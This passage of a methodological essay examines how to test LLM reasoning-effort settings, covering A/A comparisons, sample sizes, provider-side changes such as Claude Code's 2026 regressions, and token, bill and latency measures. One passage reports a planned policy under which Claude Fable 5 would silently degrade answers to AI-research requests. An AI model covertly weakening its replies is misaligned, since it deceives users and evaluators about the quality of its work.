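The remaining possibility is an undocumented difference between the requests. Anthropic says it writes the resolved effort value into the prompt, which should make the two prompts identical. A software fault, or slightly different wording when the customer sends the value, would make them differ. There is no evidence of either, but an evaluator would want to find such a problem.

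Further experiments, which Moon didn't run, could help distinguish these explanations. If the difference is due to chance, it should shrink towards zero in a larger repeat. If it is due to the order of the requests, sending "high" second should reverse it. If it is due to service conditions, it should vary between sessions. If it is due to an undocumented difference between the requests, it should persist when they are sent in random order on several days. Moon ran only one session with one fixed order, so the result is consistent with all four explanations. Moon therefore describes it as a feature of that session, not as a general effect of setting effort to high.

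The published data include five calls of each kind per problem, so anyone can compare some of the calls without the setting against others without it. The size of any gap between them would help to judge the role of chance. This comparison couldn't separate the effect of the order from that of an undocumented difference, because both arise only between the two kinds of request.

Chance seems the most likely explanation, given the nearly equal medians and Anthropic's explicit statement. But this judgement relies partly on the documentation, which an independent test should check. Moon concludes that the two forms are "distinct request contracts within one model". That is true by Moon's definition, because a contract includes the wording of the request, but the data don't establish that Anthropic's service treats the two forms differently.

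### What a response can verify

Before the main experiment, Moon examined how much an outsider can learn about a default from the response itself. Moon first recorded the documented claims about seven models, then sent 19 test requests and graded each claim by what an outsider could establish from the responses.

The best evidence came from the three GPT-5.6 models. Moon left out the effort setting, and each response listed the effort as "medium". The service couldn't have copied that value from the request, so this verifies the default for those models on that date.

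A request to Claude Fable 5 without any settings returned a response that included a block of reasoning, and a request to turn reasoning off returned an error. So the model did reason on that question, and its reasoning can't be turned off. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default reasoning level is high, but neither result verifies this.

This method could not confirm the documented defaults of two other Claude models. According to the documentation, a request without settings leaves reasoning off on Claude Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 decides whether to reason. Moon's test responses from the two models looked the same, with no reasoning block and zero reasoning tokens. A model that can reason may skip it on an easy question, and its response then looks the same as one with reasoning off. Moon therefore graded the claims about both models as resting on documentation alone, even though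 nothing in the responses contradicted them.

In the main experiment, Sonnet 5 reasoned in 140 of the 150 calls without a setting, so leaving out the setting clearly doesn't turn reasoning off. Harder questions make a better test, but one hard question isn't enough. On problem 11, all five answers without the setting were too short to contain much reasoning, so an evaluator who had tested only that problem might have concluded that reasoning was off.

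The absence of reasoning is useful evidence only on questions where the model would normally reason, and an evaluator needs several such questions. Even then, the result shows whether the model reasons but not which effort level it used. The most important claim for Moon's comparison is that Sonnet 5 runs at high effort when the request specifies no level, and the only support for it is still Anthropic's own statement.

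### Comparing a setting with itself

An evaluator could distinguish between most of the explanations for Moon's result by sending each problem with "high", again with "high" but recorded under a different label, and without the setting. The gap between the two "high" sets shows how much difference arises by chance. If the results without the setting differ from both sets by clearly more than this, chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

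The order of the conditions should be random for each problem, so that no condition always goes first. The conditions should also be mixed together throughout the test, so that a busy hour affects them all about equally. Running the test on several days shows whether the result depends on one session. None of this needs the provider's help, and randomizing the order requires no extra requests.

The same design suits an ordinary comparison of low and high effort. Adding a second set of runs at one of the levels raises the cost by half, but it lets the evaluator compare the effect with the variation between runs at the same setting. This would have mattered in a case described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), where an apparent effect went from +23.3 percentage points to −9.3 between nominally identical repetitions.

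*SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) reports a large A/A comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The benchmark has 20 tools with deliberately poor instructions, and measures whether better instructions save an agent work. Huang divided many runs with identical instructions into groups and compared the groups. On Luna, the ratio between two groups' costs for a tool ranged from 0.64 to 1.56 in 95% of the comparisons. Under the usual rule that a 10% saving counts as an improvement, 11.9% of Luna's comparisons and 9.2% of Sol's showed an improvement even though nothing had changed.

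These ratios are so wide partly because the measure counts a wrong answer as the full budget of 25 calls, so a few changed answers can change the total a lot. The ratios don't apply directly to effort comparisons, but they show why a fixed threshold such as 10% is unsafe without an A/A comparison on the same measure.

Huang's first attempt to estimate the noise was flawed because it used only the tools whose instructions had stayed the same during the main experiment. Data for these tools already existed. For Sol, this left 11 of the 20 tools, and they showed no false improvements. The methods under test tended not to change a tool's instructions when its results showed no sign of trouble, so these were the steadiest tools. An evaluator of effort settings would make the same mistake by repeating only the short, cheap tasks and applying the resulting noise estimate to the long ones.

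### How many problems it takes

Repeated calls are useful, but five calls on one problem give less information than one call on each of five problems. A model that can easily solve a problem will probably get it right every time, so the fifth correct answer adds very little. Treating Moon's 150 calls with "high" as 150 separate problems would give an accuracy interval of about 88% to 97%. Resampling by problem gives 83% to 100%, which is about twice as wide. The same applies to related questions, such as several about one text. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

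*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Giving both settings the same problems removes much of the second kind, because a hard problem lowers both scores. What remains determines how many problems an evaluator needs. In a slightly simplified form, Miller's formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times V}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}$$

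Here $n$ is the number of problems and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 allows a false alarm 5% of the time, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. $V$ measures how much the gap between the two settings varies from problem to problem. Part of it, $\omega^2$, is real variation, because a setting may help on some problems and not on others. The rest comes from noise in single answers at each setting, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and shrinks as the number of calls per problem, $K$, increases.

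Moon's accuracy interval is 7.34 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.87 points. With 30 problems, $V$ is then about 0.0105. To detect a difference of two percentage points, the evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0105}{0.02^2} \approx 206$$

problems, with five calls at each setting. That is about 2,060 calls, or roughly $155 at the prices Moon paid. With 30 problems, the same experiment would miss a real two-point difference about four times in five.

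The AIME 2026 set has only 30 problems, which is a bigger obstacle than the money. Moon avoided the AIME 2025 set because the model may have seen it in training. At low effort, Claude Sonnet had answered two of the 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning.

Moon's problems were also easy for Sonnet 5, which got more than 90% right, and easy problems produce little noise. Suppose instead that the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the problems, for which Miller calculates an average answer noise of 1/6 at each setting. This table gives the approximate number of problems needed to detect a two-point difference:

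| Effect of the setting | 1 call per problem | 5 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same on every problem | 6,500 | 1,300 | 330 |
| Varies, with a standard deviation of 15 points | 7,000 | 1,750 | 770 |

Repeating calls is as good as adding problems when the effect is the same on every problem. When the effect varies, each additional repeat helps less, and the second row never falls below about 440 problems, however many repeats are run. Effort settings usually help more on some problems than on others, so the second row is more realistic for comparing low and high effort. A benchmark with 100 tasks and one run per effort level can't reliably detect a two-point effect.

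Showing that two requests are equivalent takes still more data. As *Beyond Leaderboards* points out, failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and the evaluator checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit were two points, Moon's interval would fail because it reaches +4.67. With 206 similar problems, the interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate, so even a measured difference of one point would not rule out a true difference of more than two.

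## Settings that changed meaning under the same name

Repeated runs and a random order protect an evaluator against chance, but they don't help much if the provider changes the service between tests. When a company releases a new model version with a different default, it usually documents the change. Changes made under the same name are harder to notice. Providers have admitted to several, but for others the only evidence is an outsider's measurements or users' complaints.

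### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which uses Claude to read and edit a project's files. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed the problem and traced it to three separate changes. These also affected Claude Cowork, a related product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

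The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had run at high effort since February, and it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it made customers' usage limits last longer. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company changed the default back to high.

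Anthropic did announce this change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that a dialog told users about the new default and let them opt out. But evaluations usually run from a script, so nobody would see the dialog. Cherny also called the new default "effort=85", which suggests that the named levels stand for numbers, as users have reported for OpenAI's models. If so, Anthropic could change how much work the model does at "medium" by changing the number, and users would still see "medium". There is no evidence that it did this in March.

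The second change, on March 26, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Claude's earlier reasoning, including its reasons for past edits, normally stays in its context on every turn. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the prompt cache would have expired and the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Claude Code was supposed to shorten it by dropping the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it dropped the reasoning on every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

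The bug also stopped the servers from reusing cached work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. In those sessions, the servers probably did more computation per turn while Claude's work got worse, even though the effort setting stayed the same.

The third change came on April 16 with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one test, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company withdrew it on April 20.

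Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and never touched the effort setting would have gone through these conditions:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 3 | high | no | no |
| March 4 to 25 | medium | no | no |
| March 26 to April 6 | medium | yes | no |
| April 7 to 9 | high | yes | no |
| April 10 to 15 | high | no | no |
| April 16 to 19 | high | no | yes |
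| From April 20 | high | no | no |

An evaluator who ran the default on March 1 and again on March 20 could have mistaken the effect of lower effort for a decline in the model. Choosing the effort level explicitly would have prevented that mistake. But a comparison of medium on March 20 with high on April 17 would still have mixed the effect of effort with that of the length limit, which applied only to the April run.

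Most benchmarks would have missed the reasoning bug, because a scripted test doesn't leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic calls sessions left idle that long a "corner case", but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he wrote about the bug, and he estimated that he spends more time prompting in them than in recently started ones.

It is also easy to see how the length limit got through testing. Suppose that the 3% drop means three percentage points, that the instruction hurts every task equally, and that the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain. Miller's formula then gives

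$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (1/6 + 1/6)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with one run per task under each prompt. Few tests of coding agents are that large. The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution about the 3% itself, since Anthropic ran several tests and reported the one that showed a drop. That both models dropped makes chance a less likely explanation.

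### Testing the product or the API

Anthropic says these changes did not affect the API, which is plausible because all three were made in the requests that Claude Code sends to it. Claude Code changed its default effort, turned on an API option that clears old reasoning, and added a length limit to its prompt. An evaluator who wrote their own requests and specified the effort would have avoided all three. Anthropic does list the Agent SDK among the affected products, so results from a harness built on it may have been affected, even if the evaluator thinks of them as API results.

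The product and the API can also have different defaults when nothing has gone wrong. After the April changes, Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at xhigh effort by default, while Anthropic's API documentation lists high as the default, so "Opus 4.7 at default effort" can mean either setting.

A product may also use more than one model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes users who say that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, more often than people expect, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. If they are right, a score for Opus in Claude Code may partly reflect Haiku's work.

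A product's version number doesn't always identify what an evaluator tested. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, limits how much text the model can take in at once. *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* (2026) reports that version 0.144.5 allowed GPT-5.6 an input of 372,000 tokens and version 0.144.6 cut this to 272,000, while the API's context window stayed at 1.05 million tokens for input and output together. At least one user of an older version, 0.144.3, had already received the lower limit, because OpenAI's servers can override the value stored in the program.

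When a Codex session nears its token limit, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI's Codex team, reports that performance in OpenAI's tests fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. An agent with a history of 300,000 tokens needed no summary under the old limit but needs one under the new, lower limit. Higher effort often produces longer histories, so lowering the limit could reduce the benefit of high effort even if the effort setting itself worked exactly as before. OpenAI reportedly lowered the limit because the larger one was using up subscribers' allowances faster than intended.

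Unlike API customers, who pay for every token, subscribers pay a fixed price, which gives a provider a reason to limit the computation they use. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user who analysed her own logs, calculated that her March 2026 usage would have cost $42,121 at pay-as-you-go rates, while her subscription cost $400. Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning to reduce latency when users resumed a session, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real motive was cost. Both may have played a part. Cherny said that a user who returned to a very long session could lose a large share of their usage allowance on one message, and Anthropic told a reporter that computing capacity is limited across the industry.

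Testing through a product can still be the right choice. Someone who wants to know how well Claude Code served its users in late March should test Claude Code, with whatever faults it had, because API results would overstate its performance. But the result describes that product in that period and is weak evidence about Opus 4.6 itself.

### Faults on the provider's servers

Using the API directly doesn't guarantee a stable service either. In an earlier postmortem, published in September 2025, Anthropic described three faults in its own servers that did affect API customers. From August 5, 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a longer context window. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.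 Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

A customer whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to have later requests sent there. The misrouting could therefore affect most of an evaluator's runs at one effort level and few at another. This is worse than random misrouting, which would lower the scores at low and high effort by similar amounts.

OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 was less conclusive. Users had complained of a decline since September, and OpenAI assigned a team to look for causes full-time for a week. Tibo reports that the team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It found that some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, and removed that hardware. It also found a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. To simplify the search,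 the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. Before these changes, two customers with the same model and effort setting could have had their requests processed on different hardware, and perhaps by different software.

The same investigation found that version 0.45 of Codex had a better tool for editing files and used about 10% fewer tokens than earlier versions with equal performance. An evaluator who relied on token counts would have seen the model apparently do less work at the same effort level, although the drop was mostly in wasted work.

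OpenAI has continued to change how it runs its models. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations "at every major layer of our stack", including the software that generates the output. These optimizations can lower the computation and cost of an answer without reducing the reasoning in it.

### When another model answers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one name, but a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The following month, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model for safety, and users who had chosen GPT-4o objected. Both cases concerned ChatGPT, whereas API customers choose the model in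 each request.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how they screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. The service refused a flagged prompt or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 as a result. If Opus 4.8 answered a third of a benchmark's questions, a comparison of effort levels would mix the effect of effort on Fable 5 with its effect on Opus 4.8.

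For cybersecurity and biology, users saw a notification about the switch, so an evaluator could separate the redirected answers from the others. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would still answer some requests about AI research, but with hidden interventions that made the answers less useful. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but in a benchmark of AI research tasks, most of the questions might trigger the intervention. If it held scores down at every effort level, the evaluator would probably conclude that more reasoning doesn't help on such tasks.

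Anthropic was concerned that its model could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Willison (2026) found this justification "pretty science-fiction" and objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies. He later added that Anthropic had retreated from the policy after widespread protests from researchers. This is still a confirmed case of a provider planning to weaken answers without telling the customer. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in the model's documentation.

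### What outsiders have measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to measure this kind of change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors, but many readers took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had got worse at programming. The change in behaviour was real and would have broken some customers' software, but it was weak evidence of the model's ability.

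Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading the project first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, although the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in her report. Her logs come from ordinary work rather than a fixed set of tasks, so a change in what she asked Claude to do could have produced some of the pattern. The logs were good evidence that something had changed, but Anthropic needed its internal records to trace the change to a default, a bug and a prompt.

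InfoQ is less careful about another user's report. After Anthropic withdrew the length limit, this user claimed that similar instructions were still in the prompt and wrote a script to counteract five kinds of mistake. InfoQ treats the script's success as validating Anthropic's diagnosis, but a script that prompts Claude to reread its sources could improve the work regardless of what caused the decline.

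### Unconfirmed reports

The changes to Claude Code's default did not affect explicit requests for "high". Two allegations from summer 2026 are more serious for evaluators because they concern what a level means after the user selects it.

In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's "juice", the hidden number thought to set its reasoning effort, had fallen from 960 to 128 at max effort, reportedly during an OpenAI experiment. On July 12, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board", so that Codex and ChatGPT Work subscribers would use less of their allowance. Lowering reasoning effort would have that effect, but so would running the same reasoning more efficiently. The cut to Codex's input limit came within a day or so of the post, which gave users another reason to notice a difference.

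The announcement therefore confirms an efficiency change in the subscription products, but it doesn't establish that the meaning of "max" was reduced or that API customers received less reasoning. The numbers also have the same weaknesses as the earlier juice reports, since they come from the model's self-reports and don't translate directly into computation.

Some Codex users had already relied on juice in June, when they suspected that they were getting GPT-5.6 Sol although the menu showed GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this hidden value was their main way of detecting the switch, and that community posts suggested OpenAI was running an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. If so, the same menu choice gave different people different models, and an outside comparison of effort levels could have mixed the two.

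The August allegation is about Claude Code. BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running an experiment that made "high" perform like the old "low" for some users. The change supposedly affected versions 2.1.236 and 2.1.237 but not older versions or Opus 5. BriefTea publishes 60-word news summaries, and this one includes no measurements or reply from Anthropic. The claim is unconfirmed, but it could be tested by running the same tasks at high effort on an affected version and an older one.

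*Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese user's analysis of whether Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.8, makes a more cautious complaint. From mid-June 2026, the user noticed that output sometimes got worse, especially in Claude Code, and then recovered after a while. The analysis sensibly separates the model's weights from the layers around them. It finds too little evidence that Anthropic had swapped the weights, and points instead to layers such as the servers, the system prompt, the effort setting and the version of the program. Ordinary random variation can also look like temporary bad spells to someone who uses a model every day.

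The most extreme claim comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. Timewell reports that in September 2026 Anthropic alleged Moonshot had secretly forwarded users' Kimi requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. China's foreign ministry called the accusations against Chinese companies a smear. In July, Moonshot had denied a different claim, that it trained its models on Claude's answers.

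### How long a change can go unnoticed

These cases don't show how often a setting changes meaning, because outsiders don't know how many changes providers make. They are also a biased sample. When results get worse, users complain, which leads to investigations and sometimes to a published explanation. Changes that improve results, or make small differences in both directions, rarely get that far.

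The confirmed cases show that even the company itself can be slow to detect a problem. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026 but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its internal use of Claude Code nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, so finding the cause took more than a week. Outside evaluators don't have the company's internal logs, and many run a benchmark only once.

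A two-week test could easily span a change like these. Mixing low-effort and high-effort runs throughout the test doesn't make its scores comparable with those from an earlier month, and it also fails when a change affects only one condition. For example, on March 4 Claude Code's default effort changed from high to medium, so runs with no effort set moved to medium while runs explicitly set to high stayed at high.

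## Token counts, bills and response times as measures of compute

Evaluators usually check whether an effort setting had an effect by comparing the usage records from two levels. If the average number of reasoning tokens rises from low to high, the service evidently didn't ignore the request. The check costs nothing extra and would expose several faults in evaluation software. For example, Inspect sends all six effort levels to Mistral Medium 3.5 as "high", so a sweep would show about the same token count at every level.

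Evaluators often use the increase in tokens to measure the increase in compute. The accuracy of this measure depends on how much compute each token takes and whether the provider's count is right. Evaluators could use the bill or the response time instead, but both have their own problems.

### What a usage record contains

The sample record in Anthropic's documentation shows 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking tokens (Anthropic's name for reasoning tokens). Anthropic bills for all 348 output tokens. Subtracting the thinking tokens leaves 36, which is roughly the length of the rest of the output.

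The 312 refers to Claude's full reasoning, of which a customer can ask to see a summary or nothing. The charge is the same either way. Two summaries of similar length can come from very different amounts of reasoning, so an evaluator who compares effort levels by the length of the visible reasoning could miss a large difference. In a streamed response, the thinking count comes only at the end, so a harness that closes the connection early loses it.

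The token total doesn't exactly match the visible text either. Anthropic explains that the API reformats each request for the model and processes the model's output before returning it, so even an empty reply has an output count above zero. Glitch9, whose software connects programs to Claude, reproduces this explanation in its documentation.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* shows how far visible and billed text differed in 2025. For each model, it compares the number of characters a customer could see, including any visible reasoning, with the number of tokens billed.

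| Models | Visible characters per billed token |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 3 to 3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | about 1 |
| OpenAI's models and other Claude models | 0.3 |

Ordinary text has about three characters per token, so a ratio of 0.3 means customers could read about a tenth of what they paid for. Gemini's visible text still grew in proportion to its reasoning, unlike that of the models in the last row. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models of the time, so about 96% or more of the output was hidden.

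Nous Research also found that many of the separate reasoning counts were unreliable. For some Claude models, the count covered the rewritten reasoning instead of the original, and for some other models, it exceeded the total token count. According to Anthropic's current documentation, neither error should occur for Claude. For reanalysing results from 2025, the total output count, which Nous Research mainly used, is still the better choice.

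### Tokens as a unit of computation

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) defend completion tokens as a measure of efficiency in *LiveK12Bench*, a test made from high-school exam papers. They argue that each generated token takes exactly one pass through the model and is one unit of billing, so the count tracks both computation and cost. The count also includes hidden reasoning, so it can be used for closed models. They add that using the count removes the effects of hardware speed and model size.

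Ignoring model size makes sense in a mock exam, where tokens stand in for minutes, but it is a serious omission in a measure of computation. On a problem about apples on six trees, Nous Research found that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268, a ratio of about 12. DeepSeek-R1 also uses about 37 billion active parameters per token, compared with 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b. If computation is approximated as 2 × N × T operations, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens, DeepSeek-R1 did about 84 times as much. If both models were closed, an evaluator would know the token ratio but not the parameter counts needed to estimate the ratio of computation.

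The rule of one pass per token isn't exact either. Some services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Rejected tokens take computation but aren't included in the token count.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, matter less. Wang and colleagues found that token counts for identical prompts differed by less than 9% between the models they tested, while the lengths of the models' completions differed about fivefold. Kaiser and colleagues ranked models by efficiency per token and per character, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Neither check covers the hidden reasoning of closed models, because outsiders can't count its characters. But two effort levels of one model presumably use the same tokenizer, so the problem doesn't arise when an evaluator compares them.

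Kaiser and colleagues are more cautious about tokens than Wang and colleagues. They warn that token counts leave out arithmetic operations, energy, response time and costs that depend on how the provider runs the model. Their rankings of models by elapsed time and by hours of processor use differed from their ranking by tokens. They recommend reporting such figures alongside the token count when available, but customers of a closed model can measure only elapsed time.

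A single request can also start several attempts. In a method called self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times and the service returns the most common answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that when a provider runs more attempts than it needs, even a modest number of extra ones can raise the bill substantially, because each may contain long reasoning. If the provider bills for every attempt, the token count includes the extra work, but it is the same for four attempts of 5,000 tokens as for one of 20,000. If the provider bills only for the answer it returns, the count leaves out the tokens used in the other attempts.

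Services that coordinate several agents are even harder to interpret. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* points out that one request can trigger calls to different models, which also exchange messages with each other. If the token count combines tokens from a large model and a small one, no single value of N can convert it into computation.

### What the price adds

For two effort levels of the same model, the bill gives almost no information beyond the token count. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 has one price per token at all its effort levels, and it lists Grok 4.20 at $2.50 per million output tokens with or without reasoning. When the price is the same, the output charge is the token count multiplied by that price, so it can't reveal a change of model that the token count doesn't.

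Costs calculated by software can also be wrong. According to Anthropic's *cost tracking*, the dollar figures in its Agent SDK are estimates based on a price table built into each version. An older version can therefore report the wrong cost after a price change. The SDK also adds 10% to the token price for requests that Anthropic processes only in the United States. An evaluator who turned on that option between runs would see costs rise by about 10% with no extra reasoning.

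Differences in price per token between models reflect business decisions as well as computation. In 2025, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* listed OpenAI's prices per million output tokens as $40 for o3, $60 for o1 and $600 for o1-pro. By September 2026, o3's price had fallen to $8. Better software may have made each o3 token cheaper to produce, but customers can't tell how much of the price cut came from that. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, and attributes the fall to competition from DeepSeek-R1. The amount of arithmetic per token can't plausibly have changed that much in that time.

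List prices don't reliably predict which model will cost more to use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price produced the higher bill. In the paper's May 2026 revision, which covers 12 sets of tasks, the share is 32%.

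A model with a lower price per token can have a higher total cost, mainly because it uses more reasoning tokens. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749. Both got the right answer, and their visible answers were about equally long. Gemini's price per output token was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, but its total cost was 2.5 times as high. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero, the average number of such reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

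In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a general knowledge test. That comparison is weak evidence about reasoning models, because Haiku apparently ran without extended reasoning. In the researchers' example of two models that did use it, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on the same test.

The study makes a strong case for comparing actual bills instead of listed prices, but bills don't show which model did more computation. Across all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 209 million reasoning tokens and cost $643, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 24 million and cost $768. By the 2 × N × T rule, Opus would need more than 8.6 times as many active parameters as Gemini to have done more computation on its reasoning. Neither company publishes its model's active parameter count. The study also can't show how an effort setting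 affects costs because, as Moon points out, it ran each model at only one reasoning setting.

### What response time adds

An evaluator can measure response time without relying on the provider's records. For a single request, it is roughly

$$t \approx t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{T_{\text{seq}}}{v}$$

where $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the time in the queue, $t_{\text{prompt}}$ is the time to process the prompt, $T_{\text{seq}}$ is the number of tokens that the model generates one after another, and $v$ is its speed in tokens per second. Longer reasoning increases $T_{\text{seq}}$. A busy server increases the wait and usually lowers the speed, because more customers share the same processors. If the response time goes from 30 seconds to 45, the model may have reasoned for longer, or more people may have been using the service.

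Mixing low-effort and high-effort requests throughout the test removes much of this problem. Response time then becomes a useful check on the token count. Suppose low-effort requests average 2,000 tokens and 25 seconds, while high-effort requests average 10,000 tokens and 105 seconds. The extra 8,000 tokens took 80 seconds, or 100 tokens per second. If the visible answers also arrive at about 100 tokens per second, the figures fit one model writing one continuous text.

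If the extra 8,000 tokens had taken only 20 seconds, the speed would have been 400 tokens per second. The service might have run several attempts at once, used faster hardware or a smaller model, or overstated the token count. Response time alone wouldn't show which of these had happened, but the result would be a good reason to ask the provider.

The next table shows what an outsider would see in several hypothetical cases, compared with one ordinary low-effort request. It leaves out the charge for input and the time to process the prompt.

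| What happens at high effort | Computation | Reported tokens and bill | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model reasons five times as long | at least 5 times | 5 times | about 5 times |
| Four parallel attempts, all billed | 4 times | 4 times | about the same |
| Four parallel attempts, one billed | 4 times | the same | about the same |
| A larger model at the same price per token | more | the same | probably longer |
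| The servers are busier | the same | the same | longer |

An evaluator who looks only at token counts would get the third and fourth cases wrong, and one who looks only at response time would get the second, third and fifth wrong. Even an evaluator who uses both can't tell that the provider ran four attempts if it bills for only one.

Long responses also make compute harder to measure. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which covers older Claude models that accept a token budget, recommends batch processing for budgets above 32,000 tokens because long requests can time out. In batch processing, the provider runs requests when it has capacity, so the time until a result arrives is almost useless as a measure of compute. If an evaluator sends the requests without batching and discards those that time out, the sample loses its longest runs and the evaluator underestimates the compute used at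 high effort.

### Tasks with a known amount of work

Petty and colleagues check indirectly whether hidden reasoning performs the computation a problem requires. They use a task whose computational complexity is well understood. The model receives a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and must decide whether those rules can produce a particular string. The grammars have up to about 500 rules of the main type, and the strings have up to 50 symbols.

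Standard methods for this task take time proportional to $G \times \ell^3$, where $G$ is the number of grammar rules and $\ell$ is the length of the string, so doubling the length with the same grammar would multiply the time by 8. The researchers estimate that a language model that writes out its steps needs between about $G \times \ell^{1.7}$ and $G \times \ell^6$ of them, so the same doubling should multiply the steps by at least $2^{1.7}$, or about 3.2.

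OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which the researchers tested in spring 2025, did not follow this pattern. Their token counts peaked at roughly a tenth of the allowed maximum and then fell as the strings got longer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose written steps are visible, showed a similar peak and decline. The researchers had GPT-5 classify those steps and found that the GPT-4.1 models switched from applying the rules to guessing at about the string length where their token counts began to fall. They conclude that o3 and o4-mini must have done the same. This fits the scores, which were 70% for o3 and 59% for o4-mini on a test where guessing gets 50%.

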